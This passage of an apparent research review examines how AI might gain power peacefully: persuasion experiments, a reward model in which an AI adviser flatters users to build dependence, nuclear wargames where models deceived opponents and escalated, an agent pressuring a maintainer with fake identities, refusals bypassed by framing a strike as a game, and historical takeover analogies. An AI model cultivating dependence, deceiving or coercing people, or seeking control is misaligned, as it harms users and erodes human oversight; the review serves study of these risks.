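Sam Altman worried that a model the whole world talks to might gradually persuade everyone of something, and Tyler Cowen replied that people are hard to persuade. These findings show that Cowen was mostly right for a single policy over eight weeks. But Altman had in mind a model that influenced many beliefs over many years, and Velez and colleagues gave their model deliberately cautious instructions.

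Suppose a country will vote on letting an AI run its budget, and 45% of voters are in favour. If an open conversation with a chatbot raised support by 21 points among those who had one, about a quarter of all voters would need one just before the vote to bring support to 50%. If the conversations happened ten months earlier and only 14% of the effect survived, as in the contest with expert persuaders, even reaching every voter would bring support to only about 48%. An AI could do better by talking to people repeatedly or concentrating on a few officials. None of these experiments tested persuasion on people with real power to give away.

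Influence seems to be much stronger when people ask an AI to help them decide. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose a book from a selection in which one in five was sponsored. With ordinary search results, 22% chose a sponsored book, hardly more than by chance. With a chatbot instructed to promote the sponsored books, 61% did, and with one instructed to promote them subtly, 41% did. Most people care less about which book they read than about how their country is run, so the effect may be weaker for political decisions.

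### An adviser that can only talk

Some safety researchers have hoped to make a powerful AI safe by restricting it to answering questions, since people could always ignore the answers. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) argues that this protection can weaken as people use the AI. For example, a driver who finds that an AI's directions are usually right stops checking them, and a year later couldn't find the way alone.

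Oberman turns this idea into a mathematical model. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the share of a person's behaviour in round $t$ that follows the AI's advice. Then

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t),$$

where $\eta$ is how strongly the AI's message builds reliance and $\delta$ is how quickly reliance fades. If $\eta$ is 0.01 and reliance doesn't fade, someone who starts by ignoring the AI will follow it about 63% of the time after 100 such messages.

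The AI in the model receives a reward whenever the user approves of its reply. It can give the most helpful answer, or it can give a slightly less useful one that makes the user more dependent, perhaps by flattering them. Oberman assumes that dependent users second-guess the AI less and so rate all its later replies more highly. Building dependence therefore means giving up some reward now for more later, which increases the total only if the relationship lasts long enough.

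In Oberman's example, the AI loses 0.1 units of approval when it sends a message that builds dependence. If the user is new, the AI then gains 0.01 units in each later round, and it values each round 5% less than the one before. In a 15-round session, the gains from sending such a message at the start are worth about 0.097 units, so the AI does better to be helpful. In a 16-round session, they are worth about 0.102 units, so the AI does better to build dependence. If the session never ended, the AI would send 64 of these messages, until the user followed its advice about 47% of the time. If it valued each round only 1% less than the one before, it would continue until the user followed its advice about 90% of the time.

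A safety test before release would miss this, because each message looks harmless and the user's reliance starts low. Oberman finds that wiping the AI's memory often enough removes its reason to build dependence. A limit on the AI's influence, imposed from outside the conversation, would reduce what people could lose from then on. But neither measure would reverse the effects of advice people had already taken, and the officials who enforced the limit might depend on AI advice themselves.

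Oberman supports all this with theorems about the model and presents no data on people. The conclusions assume that users approve more of an AI the more they rely on it, which is plausible but needs testing. The model also leaves out people who use advice to make a better plan of their own, such as a driver who sees an odd detour, guesses there is traffic ahead and picks another road.

The eight-week field experiment offers an indirect comparison, because Velez and colleagues measured opinions on one policy, not how often people did what the chatbot advised. Trust in the chatbot rose a little during the first month, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, which fits the idea that reliance grows with use. But the secret persuasion did not clearly become more effective over time.

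### Threats and concessions in simulated crises

Researchers have put models in charge of imaginary governments to find out whether the models prefer peaceful means. In the early experiments that Fujimoto and Benz review, five models mostly chose peaceful actions, but all escalated to some extent, and most of them occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons. A later test of 12 newer models gave similar results.

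In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

| Model | Games in which it reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Games in which it reached the level of threatening all-out nuclear attack | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
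|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The 14% figure for GPT-5.2 comes from two games in which it chose a lower level and a simulated accident raised that choice to the top level. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

The models hardly bargained. Eight of the options involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing badly. The most conciliatory move they made was returning to the starting position, in about 7% of their choices. Threats didn't work well, since opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

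They also deceived each other. On average, their actions matched their announcements about 70% of the time. Claude did what it had announced in 84% of its low-level moves, which built trust, but at higher levels it usually acted more aggressively than it had said it would.

These results look bad for a peaceful takeover, but those of another large test look better. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. They recommended threatening nuclear force more often, 8% to 22% of the time depending on the model.

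GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. The results differ partly because Payne counts games, which lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use one at least once in about 28% of games of that length. The rest of the difference probably comes from the set-up, since Payne's models faced an opponent who kept escalating, while Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation.

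The models also looked more willing to compromise when they could write their own answer, so a fixed list of options can hide a willingness to make deals. In a small follow-up, Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to the options. In the arms control scenarios, models chose it in 14 of 24 cases, and each time they proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

### What changed the models' choices

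Time pressure had the most dramatic effect. When Payne's scenarios had no deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained, using tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games, and lost every game against the other models. When it faced defeat by a fixed date, it used them in every game and won 75% of the games. Some opponents had learned to expect restraint and didn't anticipate the attack. The scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, so other details in them may have contributed to the change.

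This pattern resembles the objection Barnett took most seriously, that an AI may attack because its developers are about to replace it. An AI that behaved peacefully for years might still turn to force if it learned that it would be replaced in a month, and a safety test without a deadline wouldn't reveal this.

The models' recommendations also shifted a lot in response to changes that should have mattered little. Jensen and colleagues put different countries into the same scenarios, and models recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use in 31% of cases when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies. But when the researchers asked the same crisis question five times, changing only the order of the options, a model gave the same answer every time in just 43% of cases. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend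 Nuclear Strike?* (2026) varied only the language of the question, and some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute between allies over Greenland. All eight models escalated more when the wording encouraged coercion and much less when it stressed law and shared norms. Escalation in this study included economic pressure, hostile statements and leaving the alliance, so a model could score highly without using force.

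Models also differ in simpler games. Payne describes an earlier tournament in which models repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma, the game that Salib and Goldstein use in their argument for AI rights. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this greatly lowered their scores, and Claude adapted to its opponent. AI models may therefore share no general preference between force and trade, and a lot could depend on which company's system became powerful.

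### Playing a part

A model may treat a simulated crisis as a game, so its choices there may not predict what it would do in a real one. Payne told his models what kind of leader to play, including one who liked taking risks. Every game ended with a winner, and the models may have learned from history books and thrillers how such stories usually go. None of the simulations tested the choice that matters most for a peaceful takeover, which is whether an AI with its own goals would pursue them through trade if it had decades to do so.

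Whether a model takes part can depend on how researchers ask the question. In the Japanese-language study, several models refused to say whether a country should launch a nuclear strike when researchers asked directly, but all nine played when the same decision was a move in an academic game. This suggests that the games overstate how readily these models would recommend a real attack, and that someone could get such a recommendation by presenting the decision as a game.

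In a test the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in July 2026, an AI agent used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). This shows that conduct can be non-violent but dishonest. The institute couldn't establish how far the agent thought the situation was fictional, but a model that believes it is in a test can still affect real people.

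## What the use of AI shows about reliance and delegation

Records of ordinary use show what people hand over to AI when no researcher has asked them to, and whether they take it back.

Use, dependence and loss of control can look alike from the outside. Suppose a town council has an AI plan its rubbish collections. As long as a clerk checks the plan each week and could write one herself, the council is only using the AI. Once she retires and nobody replaces her, the council depends on the AI, because switching it off would leave rubbish in the streets for weeks. The council loses control only if it can no longer change the plan or replace the AI, even if it is willing to put up with the uncollected rubbish. Only a loss of control could amount to a takeover, and most of the evidence so far is about use and dependence.

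### Personal decisions

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude on its consumer website from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic at the time, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that don't reflect their own values, or acts against those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into putting economic needs above wildlife, or write a public comment for her that misstates her view.

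Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what somebody deeply values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured *potential* disempowerment, or whether a conversation was of a kind that could have these effects. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding, and a more capable one rated the rest.

| What the AI might distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe | What counts as severe |
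|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | The user routinely leaves moral judgments to the AI |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | The user hands over many decisions in many parts of life |

Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but at 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have a severe potential to distort beliefs. The last row shows the kind closest to delegation. Moderate cases of this kind, in which people regularly handed over some significant decisions, were about 50 times as common as severe ones.

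The rates were much higher for personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with about 5% for health and less than 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. Some people repeatedly asked Claude for romantic messages, apparently sent them word for word, and followed its instructions about how many hours to wait before replying. Others asked questions like "should I shower or eat first". In its summary of the study, Anthropic stresses that Claude wasn't pushing these people, and that they gave up their judgment voluntarily while Claude went along with it.

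Evidence of actual harm was rarer. Sharma and colleagues found signs that someone had adopted a false belief in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and signs that someone had acted against their own values in about 1 in 5,600. Several people regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and one comment was "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret taking an AI's advice may not return to tell it.

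Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment higher than average. Ratings fell below average when people seemed to regret what they had done, but stayed high when people had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they hadn't noticed. Oberman's model of an AI adviser assumes that people approve more of an AI as they come to depend on it. The ratings are consistent with this assumption, but they come from different conversations and don't follow the same person over time.

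Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Potential disempowerment became more common, especially from about June 2025, though moderate and severe cases stayed below 10%. People were discussing personal matters more often, but the rates also rose within those subjects. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it could also have happened because users became more comfortable confiding in Claude, or because different people were leaving ratings. For example, as models made fewer simple mistakes, fewer people may have left ratings just to complain about them. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any single cause.

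The rates are approximate. Claude's rating was within one level of a human's in more than 95% of test cases, but the scale had only four levels. If every level were equally common, random guesses would come that close more than 60% of the time. The results also cover one company's consumer product and treat each conversation separately, so they would not show whether someone gradually handed over more decisions across a hundred short chats.

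The definition of situational disempowerment also leaves out power. It doesn't cover a person who lets an AI make every decision, as long as the decisions fit her values and she understands her situation. It does cover someone who comes to believe in an imaginary conspiracy, even though no AI has gained control of anything. Kulveit and colleagues worry instead that institutions will stop needing people. Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible connection between the two problems. If people who use AI outcompete those who don't, and AI slightly distorts the work it helps produce, a growing share of important work could reflect values that nobody chose. Sharma and colleagues' conversation data can't show whether this is happening.

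### Who directs the work

People who use AI for work mostly stay involved. Anthropic (2026) let outside researchers design their own studies of its usage data, and a Stanford University group analysed about 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. In more than half of them, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect others or are hard to undo. But in nearly three-quarters of the conversations, people set the direction while Claude assisted, and they usually adapted what it wrote.

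People can adapt a text without checking it. Someone can make a legal letter shorter and more polite without noticing that it cites a law that doesn't exist. The Stanford group also found that people varied in how much of Claude's work they understood, even when they were directing it. A better measure of oversight would be how often people catch a serious mistake before acting on it.

Programmers divide decisions with AI in a similar way. Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that people made most of the planning decisions, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. People still set the goal, but many important choices come up during the work. For example, a person may ask for a faster payment system and never learn that the AI made it faster by removing a fraud check.

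These studies probably overstate how much people direct AI in general. The coding sessions were interactive, so a person took part in each one. According to Anthropic's appendix, the Stanford study left out business accounts and companies that connect Claude directly to their own software. Those companies seem to delegate much more. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that nearly eight in ten business interactions with Claude were automated. If a company's software sends Claude 10,000 invoices overnight, its staff may look only at the few that Claude marks as suspicious.

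### AI's share of the work at AI companies

AI companies are among the heaviest users of their own systems, so they may show where other employers are heading. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports that Claude now writes 90% of its own code, citing documents that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. A note by Kwa (2026) of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024.

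So much code could become difficult to review. Suppose an engineer used to add 200 lines a day, which a colleague could read carefully in an hour. Eight times as many lines would take the colleague a full working day. The colleague might then have to rely on automated tests, read only some of the code, or ask another AI to check it.

In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

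More code doesn't mean equally more research, because when code is easy to produce, people ask for programs they wouldn't have bothered to write themselves. All of Kwa's models imply that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's output if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, though some of his colleagues disagree. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic didn't think its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. According to The Decoder, the company had also warned that lines of code overstate the gain.

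Who chooses what to work on next matters more for control than who writes the code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test that compared Claude's choice of the next step with a researcher's in real projects. Claude's choice was at least as good 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The test used points where people were likely to struggle, so it may exaggerate Claude's general ability. But if the trend continues, researchers will have less reason to overrule Claude, like the chess players in Sam Altman's example, whose input only made the computer play worse.

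In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, and most said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work, according to its *Societal Impacts* page. The answers might be different now that Claude does much more. Anthropic could still tell Claude to stop, as OpenAI did with its own models when it paused training in 2026. Anthropic depends on Claude because stopping it would greatly reduce productivity, but this dependence isn't a loss of control.

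### AI in government

Albania has an AI system with the title of minister. Prime Minister Edi Rama unveiled the system, called Diella, on 11 September 2025 (EUISS, 2025). It officially oversees public procurement, the government's purchases from private companies. A week later, its avatar, a woman in traditional Albanian dress, told parliament that it was "not here to replace people, but to help them" (Fortune, 2025). Rama promised that procurement would be completely free of corruption. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to adopt AI partly to reduce corruption.

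Diella may have much less power than a human minister. The Decoder's *Albania turns to AI in fight against corruption in public contracts* reports that it was unclear how much human oversight there would be, and DW reports that people may write the avatar's script. If officials write the speeches and make the decisions, Diella is a new way of presenting the government. Officials have delegated something important if the system chooses who wins contracts, but Rama could presumably still dismiss Diella.

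Albania's less famous uses of AI might affect more decisions. Brojka (2026), in *AI in public Procurement*, writes that the government uses AI to translate its laws and bring them into line with EU law. Lawyers could check every clause or check a sample and trust the rest. Albania also plans to give 83 members of parliament their own AI assistants by the end of 2026. McCarthy Tétrault, a Canadian law firm, explains that these would record sessions, summarise what a member had missed and suggest responses during debates. The members would still vote, but if all the assistants ran on the same model, the same mistake in their summaries could mislead all 83 members at once.

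Elsewhere, politicians have started using chatbots without any official programme. Sharma and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that British members of parliament use them to help write speeches. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* in 2025 that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion. Politicians could come to depend on chatbots if they stopped forming their own opinion first, but a second opinion could also help them notice a weak argument. It would be useful to know how often politicians change a decision because of the advice, and how often they reject it.

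### People who defended GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT for most users. Many of them protested under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days that month. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to the model and 13% described relying on it, mostly for work. One student told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying users.

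OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o succeeded despite users' objections. On 29 January 2026, the company announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). It said that it had made its newer models warmer and easier to customise, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Given the size of ChatGPT's audience, that could still have been hundreds of thousands of people. Users planned demonstrations at OpenAI's headquarters (PiunikaWeb, 2026), and some began building their own versions of the model (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The #keep4o movement called the decision the "unethical liquidation of a sophisticated cognitive asset" (*#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE*, 2026).

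*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a relationship with it, 29% mentioned users' rights, and 28% said that nothing else was as good. About 12% of the posts that made a specific demand concerned rights or welfare, a category that combines the interests of people and AI. These percentages are provisional because Wu used a smaller version of GPT-4o to sort the posts and has only partly checked the results. Both studies looked only at people who used the hashtag, so they can't show how typical the protesters were.

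People can come to defend a model simply because they like talking to it, and no AI had to organise this campaign. *Empathy Is Not What Changed (2026)* reports one researcher's warning that a model optimised to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. The protesters defended GPT-4o, but Wu quotes a member of OpenAI's technical staff who called it "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. If a future system were dangerous and equally well liked, its developer might face the same kind of opposition from many more people.

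But OpenAI was able to remove GPT-4o once few people still used it and the company had a better replacement. The protesters had influence only if OpenAI was willing to listen, and they had no way to keep the model running on the company's computers. A model that brought in most of OpenAI's income would have been harder to retire, because investors might have defended it.

The episode is weaker evidence that people could give up AI altogether. When GPT-4o disappeared, its users could switch to GPT-5.2, just as the town council could hire another company to plan its rubbish collections. Switching keeps any one AI system from becoming irreplaceable, but it can leave people as dependent on AI as before.

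### Taking work back

Companies and governments have sometimes set limits on AI or reversed a decision to use it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter people too much. The reversal was easy because the company still had the previous version.

Reversals can also follow pressure from workers. In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system. The workers' union took the case to a tribunal and argued that call volumes were rising. The bank apologised the next month and let the staff keep their jobs. Hollywood's writers won broader protection after their 2023 strike. Their contract lets them use AI if the studio agrees, but a studio can't force them to use it.

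Legislators have also reserved some work for people. In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering AI therapy and barred therapists from letting AI make treatment decisions. But the law can't easily stop someone from confiding in a general chatbot. In the Claude conversations where Sharma and colleagues found strong attachment, people most often treated Claude as a substitute for a therapist.

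These cases suggest that delegation can be reversed, but they happened early, while people who could do the work were still available. The bank could keep its 45 employees because they hadn't left yet. If it had changed course five years later, it might have had to recruit and train a new team. Rules like the writers' contract could make later reversals easier, because they keep some people practising a skill that employers might otherwise stop paying for.

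## Historical comparisons

Nobody has ever handed power to a superintelligence, so people on both sides of the argument look for similar past events. Forecasters call a set of such events a reference class. They count how often an outcome occurred in the set, then adjust for how the new case differs. Most of the disagreement about AI is over which reference class to use.

### Shares of power

Matthew Barnett, who expects misaligned AIs to trade with people, has pointed to how wealth is distributed among individuals, revenue among companies and power among nations. In each case a few holders have far more than the rest, but one holder rarely has more than about 80% of the total. Barnett therefore thinks that a single AI, or a united group of them, is unlikely to be able to take over the world. He accepts that revolutions are also a reasonable comparison, and that some succeed.

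Someone in the same discussion replied that he should compare the power of different species. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people do.

Both comparisons could be right. No person holds more than a tiny share of humanity's power, and people never united against gorillas, but they still cleared the gorillas' forests while competing with each other for the land. Barnett's figures are evidence against one AI ruling everybody, but AI systems could also take over with power spread among thousands of them. The figures also depend on where he looks, since one government controls nearly all the organised armed force inside most countries.

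*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a rough 2023 review by Freitas-Groff, has the largest collection of such comparisons. It estimates the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction within 50 years, and the share of people's current resources that it would control.

| Comparison | Average estimate for extinction | Average estimate for AI's share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| A newly capable species | 6.7% | 6% |
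| Other threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% | – |
| Governments and companies | – | 20% |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 14% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 31% |
| Defects in products | 2.3% | – |

Different ways of combining these give a chance of extinction between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, and a share of resources between 5% and 60%, with averages of about 16% to 26%. The 31% in the table can't be a correct average because the estimates behind it range from 34% to 69%, so the overall average of about 16% is probably a little too low.

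Small choices change the results greatly. About half of very large animal species died out after humans arrived. In one estimate, Freitas-Groff divides this by eight, because there are eight species of great ape and the other seven have caused no known extinctions, and gets about 6%. Dividing by all 450 or so primate species gives 0.1%. The share of resources is just as uncertain. Humans use about half of the world's land, but humans and their domesticated animals make up only 4% of animal life by weight.

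An expected share of 20% could also mean either that AI is certain to get a fifth of everything, which wouldn't be a takeover, or that it has a one in five chance of getting everything. Freitas-Groff combines estimates of both kinds, and neither kind shows whether AI would gain its share by force or by trade.

Critics call this sort of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep offering examples that suit its view. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that comparing them shows which ones a high or low estimate depends on. In this review, the more weight someone gives to what humans did to other animals, the more worried they should be.

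### Small groups with local allies

The Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early 1500s show that a small group can gain control of a much larger population. In a 2020 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on *AI 2027*, used three of these conquests to argue that an AI could take over even if it started with very little.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later, he made his final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers during a civil war, took the emperor hostage and gave orders through him. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, seized ports that let Portugal control trade in the Indian Ocean. In several of his battles, the other side had more cannons.

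Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors won because they had somewhat better technology and were better at strategy and diplomacy, probably through experience. His later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you", where each victory brings new allies who help win the next. He expects an AI takeover to be mostly nonmilitary. His earlier essay imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them, and the advisers somehow ending up in charge.

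The conquests were extremely violent. Pizarro's men shot the emperor's attendants and later murdered him. They then fought rebellions, and each other, until 1572. Cortés's allies joined him by agreement, but the Spanish later broke their treaties and ruled the allies as well. Those allies had wanted his help in a war, so his offer included force. An AI could instead offer a weak country better technology, as Agent-4 does in the AI Futures Project's scenario, but the country would face the same risk of betrayal.

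Disease complicates the comparison. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, a textbook account, attributes the fall of Tenochtitlán as much to smallpox as to Spanish arms and strategy. One critic of Kokotajlo's essay thought disease was the main cause of both American conquests. Kokotajlo replied that Afonso had no help from disease, and that an empire with a tenth of its people left would still have vastly outnumbered Pizarro's men. The critic answered that a society which loses nine-tenths of its people also loses its chain of command, and so loses much more than nine-tenths of its strength. If the critic is right, the American conquests had little to do with clever diplomacy and are a better precedent for an AI that starts a pandemic.

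### Kings who kept their thrones

Power has sometimes changed hands with much less bloodshed. Medieval kings called parliaments when they wanted new taxes and dismissed them when they liked. By the early twentieth century, elected parliaments made policy in much of northern Europe, including several countries that still had kings. Congleton argues in *Perfecting Parliament* that this happened through a long series of mostly lawful bargains. Kings and parliaments each had authority over certain decisions, and they could trade it like property. Congleton doubts that fear of revolution explains the reforms, since few of these countries faced a serious threat of one.

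The Glorious Revolution of 1688, which led to constitutional monarchy in England, is a less peaceful example. Greif and Rubin conclude in *Endogenous Political Legitimacy* that Parliament had no army at the time and couldn't credibly threaten to raise one. But William of Orange arrived with a Dutch army, and Parliament's supporters had executed a king less than forty years earlier.

The handover could also take much longer than it seemed to. Davidsson (2025), in *How Parliamentarism Developed in Western Europe*, examined changes of government in eleven countries and noted when a monarch or president overrode parliament, for example by forcing a government to resign. Other scholars date parliamentary rule in Belgium to 1847. The king left governments alone for almost 25 years, but then Leopold II forced out one prime minister in 1871 and another in 1884, and later kings did the same. The last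 successful royal intervention came in 1950, and when King Baudouin asked a government to resign in 1960, it refused.

An observer in 1870 might reasonably have decided that the Belgian king was a figurehead. Reading the constitution wouldn't have helped, because the king's power changed in practice while the text stayed the same. It might be just as hard to tell when AI had taken over a government, because officials who always follow an AI's advice may simply agree with it. Looking at the times they tried to overrule it, as Davidsson does with kings, would be more informative, but there might be very few of them.

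The University of Aberdeen's *The End of the Whig Constitution* explains that the British monarch kept large legal powers but came to use them on the advice of ministers. Sam Altman's imagined president, who signs whatever a model recommends, would be in a similar position. But British ministers answer to Parliament and can be replaced by voters, while an AI adviser that nobody could dismiss would have the ministers' power without those limits.

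*Democracy by Mistake* (Treisman, 2020) examined every transition to democracy since 1800. In more than two-thirds, rulers were trying to prevent democracy and made mistakes that weakened their control. Deliberate choice might explain up to about a third. If people make similar mistakes with AI, they may be more likely to lose power to it through a series of misjudgements than through a deal they understood.

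Rulers who negotiate their exit often protect themselves. *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* documents how outgoing regimes write constitutions that give them legal immunity and an unfair advantage in politics and the economy. The deal that ended apartheid in South Africa protected the jobs of soldiers, police and civil servants, most of whom were white. People could demand similar guarantees before handing power to AI. But South Africa's old elite also kept much of the economy, so the new government had reason to keep them cooperative. People might not have anything comparable that a superintelligence needed.

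### Assemblies that voted power away

Some groups have given up power in a single vote. On 23 March 1933 the German parliament voted 444 to 94 to let Hitler's government make laws without it, including laws that changed the constitution. In July 1940 the French National Assembly gave full powers to Marshal Pétain. Ermakoff studied both decisions in *Ruling Oneself Out* and found the usual explanations inadequate.

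Politika's *Abdication and political collapse* sets out the argument for the German case. Fear can't fully explain the vote, because the Social Democrats were in more danger than the Catholic Centre Party, yet every Social Democrat present voted no while the Centre Party voted yes. Ignorance doesn't explain it well either, because Centre leaders had publicly warned that the Nazis wanted a monopoly of power. The Centre Party didn't simply agree with Hitler. Heinrich Brüning, one of its leading members, called the bill "the most monstrous thing" anyone had ever asked of a parliament.

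According to Ermakoff, many deputies were unsure what to do and wanted to do whatever their colleagues did. The Centre Party's chairman told them that nobody could take responsibility for voting alone. Understanding Society's *Non-action in times of catastrophe* (2019) compares this to an assurance game, in which people will resist if each is confident that enough others will too.

The outcome of a vote can depend on a few people. Suppose a parliament of 100 is deciding whether to let an AI control its budget. Ten members have publicly promised to vote no. Another 30 will join them once at least ten others have promised, and the other 60 will join once at least 40 have. The 30 join, then the 60, and the proposal fails 100 to 0. But if the AI persuades just two of the first ten to change sides, nobody else joins the remaining eight, and the proposal passes 92 to 8. In experiments, AI changes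 the average person's opinion only modestly, but that might be enough if it changed the minds of two people in positions like these.

Neither the German vote of 1933 nor the French vote of 1940 was a peaceful transfer of power. In Germany, a Nazi crowd outside the building threatened trouble if the bill failed, and the Communist deputies were in hiding or in jail. France voted just after Germany had defeated it. Spain in November 1976 is a better example. The Franco dictatorship's assembly approved a reform that abolished the assembly and led to parliamentary democracy. But its members gave up power to other humans, and could hope to win some of it back in elections.

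### States that live on oil

Kulveit and colleagues use oil-rich states as their closest example of governments that don't need their citizens' taxes. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Oil states might be undemocratic for other reasons, so Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods, some from as early as 1800. They found that countries didn't generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Andersen and Ross re-examined the data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that oil did hinder transitions to democracy, but only after the 1970s. By then many governments had taken over their oil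 industries from foreign companies and were keeping more of the money. That timing fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument, which is about a government's own income, but oil's overall effect on democracy is still disputed.

Losing democratic influence doesn't always make people poor. A government that doesn't need its people's taxes can treat them well or badly. Qatar hardly taxes its citizens and gives them secure jobs and free health care. In Equatorial Guinea, oil enriched the ruling family while much of the population stayed poor.

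Qatar also shows that being needed isn't enough to give people power. Foreigners do most of the country's work but have far fewer rights than its citizens. Employers can replace one foreign worker with another, and the government can deport anyone who organises a protest. So if AI made each person easy to replace, people might lose influence well before it could do all their work.

### Breaking the machines

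Jedlička cites the Luddites and the Swing rioters as precedents for resistance to AI, but the two movements had rather different results. In 1811 and 1812 the Luddites, English textile workers, attacked machines that threatened their wages and jobs. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent in thousands of soldiers. The authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813, and textile companies kept mechanising.

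From 1830, farm labourers in southern and eastern England destroyed threshing machines, which had taken away much of their winter work. The government executed 19 people for these Swing Riots and transported hundreds to Australia. But the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé found in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines didn't return on the old scale for years. Many farmers could easily do without the machines, which had saved them little money because labour was so cheap.

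The Swing Riots may also have helped to change Parliament. *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck, 2015) found that areas near riots were more likely to elect supporters of political reform in 1831. The next year, Parliament extended the vote to more men. This is evidence against Congleton's view that fear of revolt did little to bring about reform, at least in Britain.

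Companies would probably defend AI more as mill owners defended textile machinery than as farmers defended threshing machines, because giving it up would cost them so much. Resistance to AI could still win political concessions even if it failed to stop the technology. The revolts against both kinds of machine also faced soldiers and magistrates, some of whom sympathised with the rioters, whereas automated police would not.

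### A newcomer that can make copies

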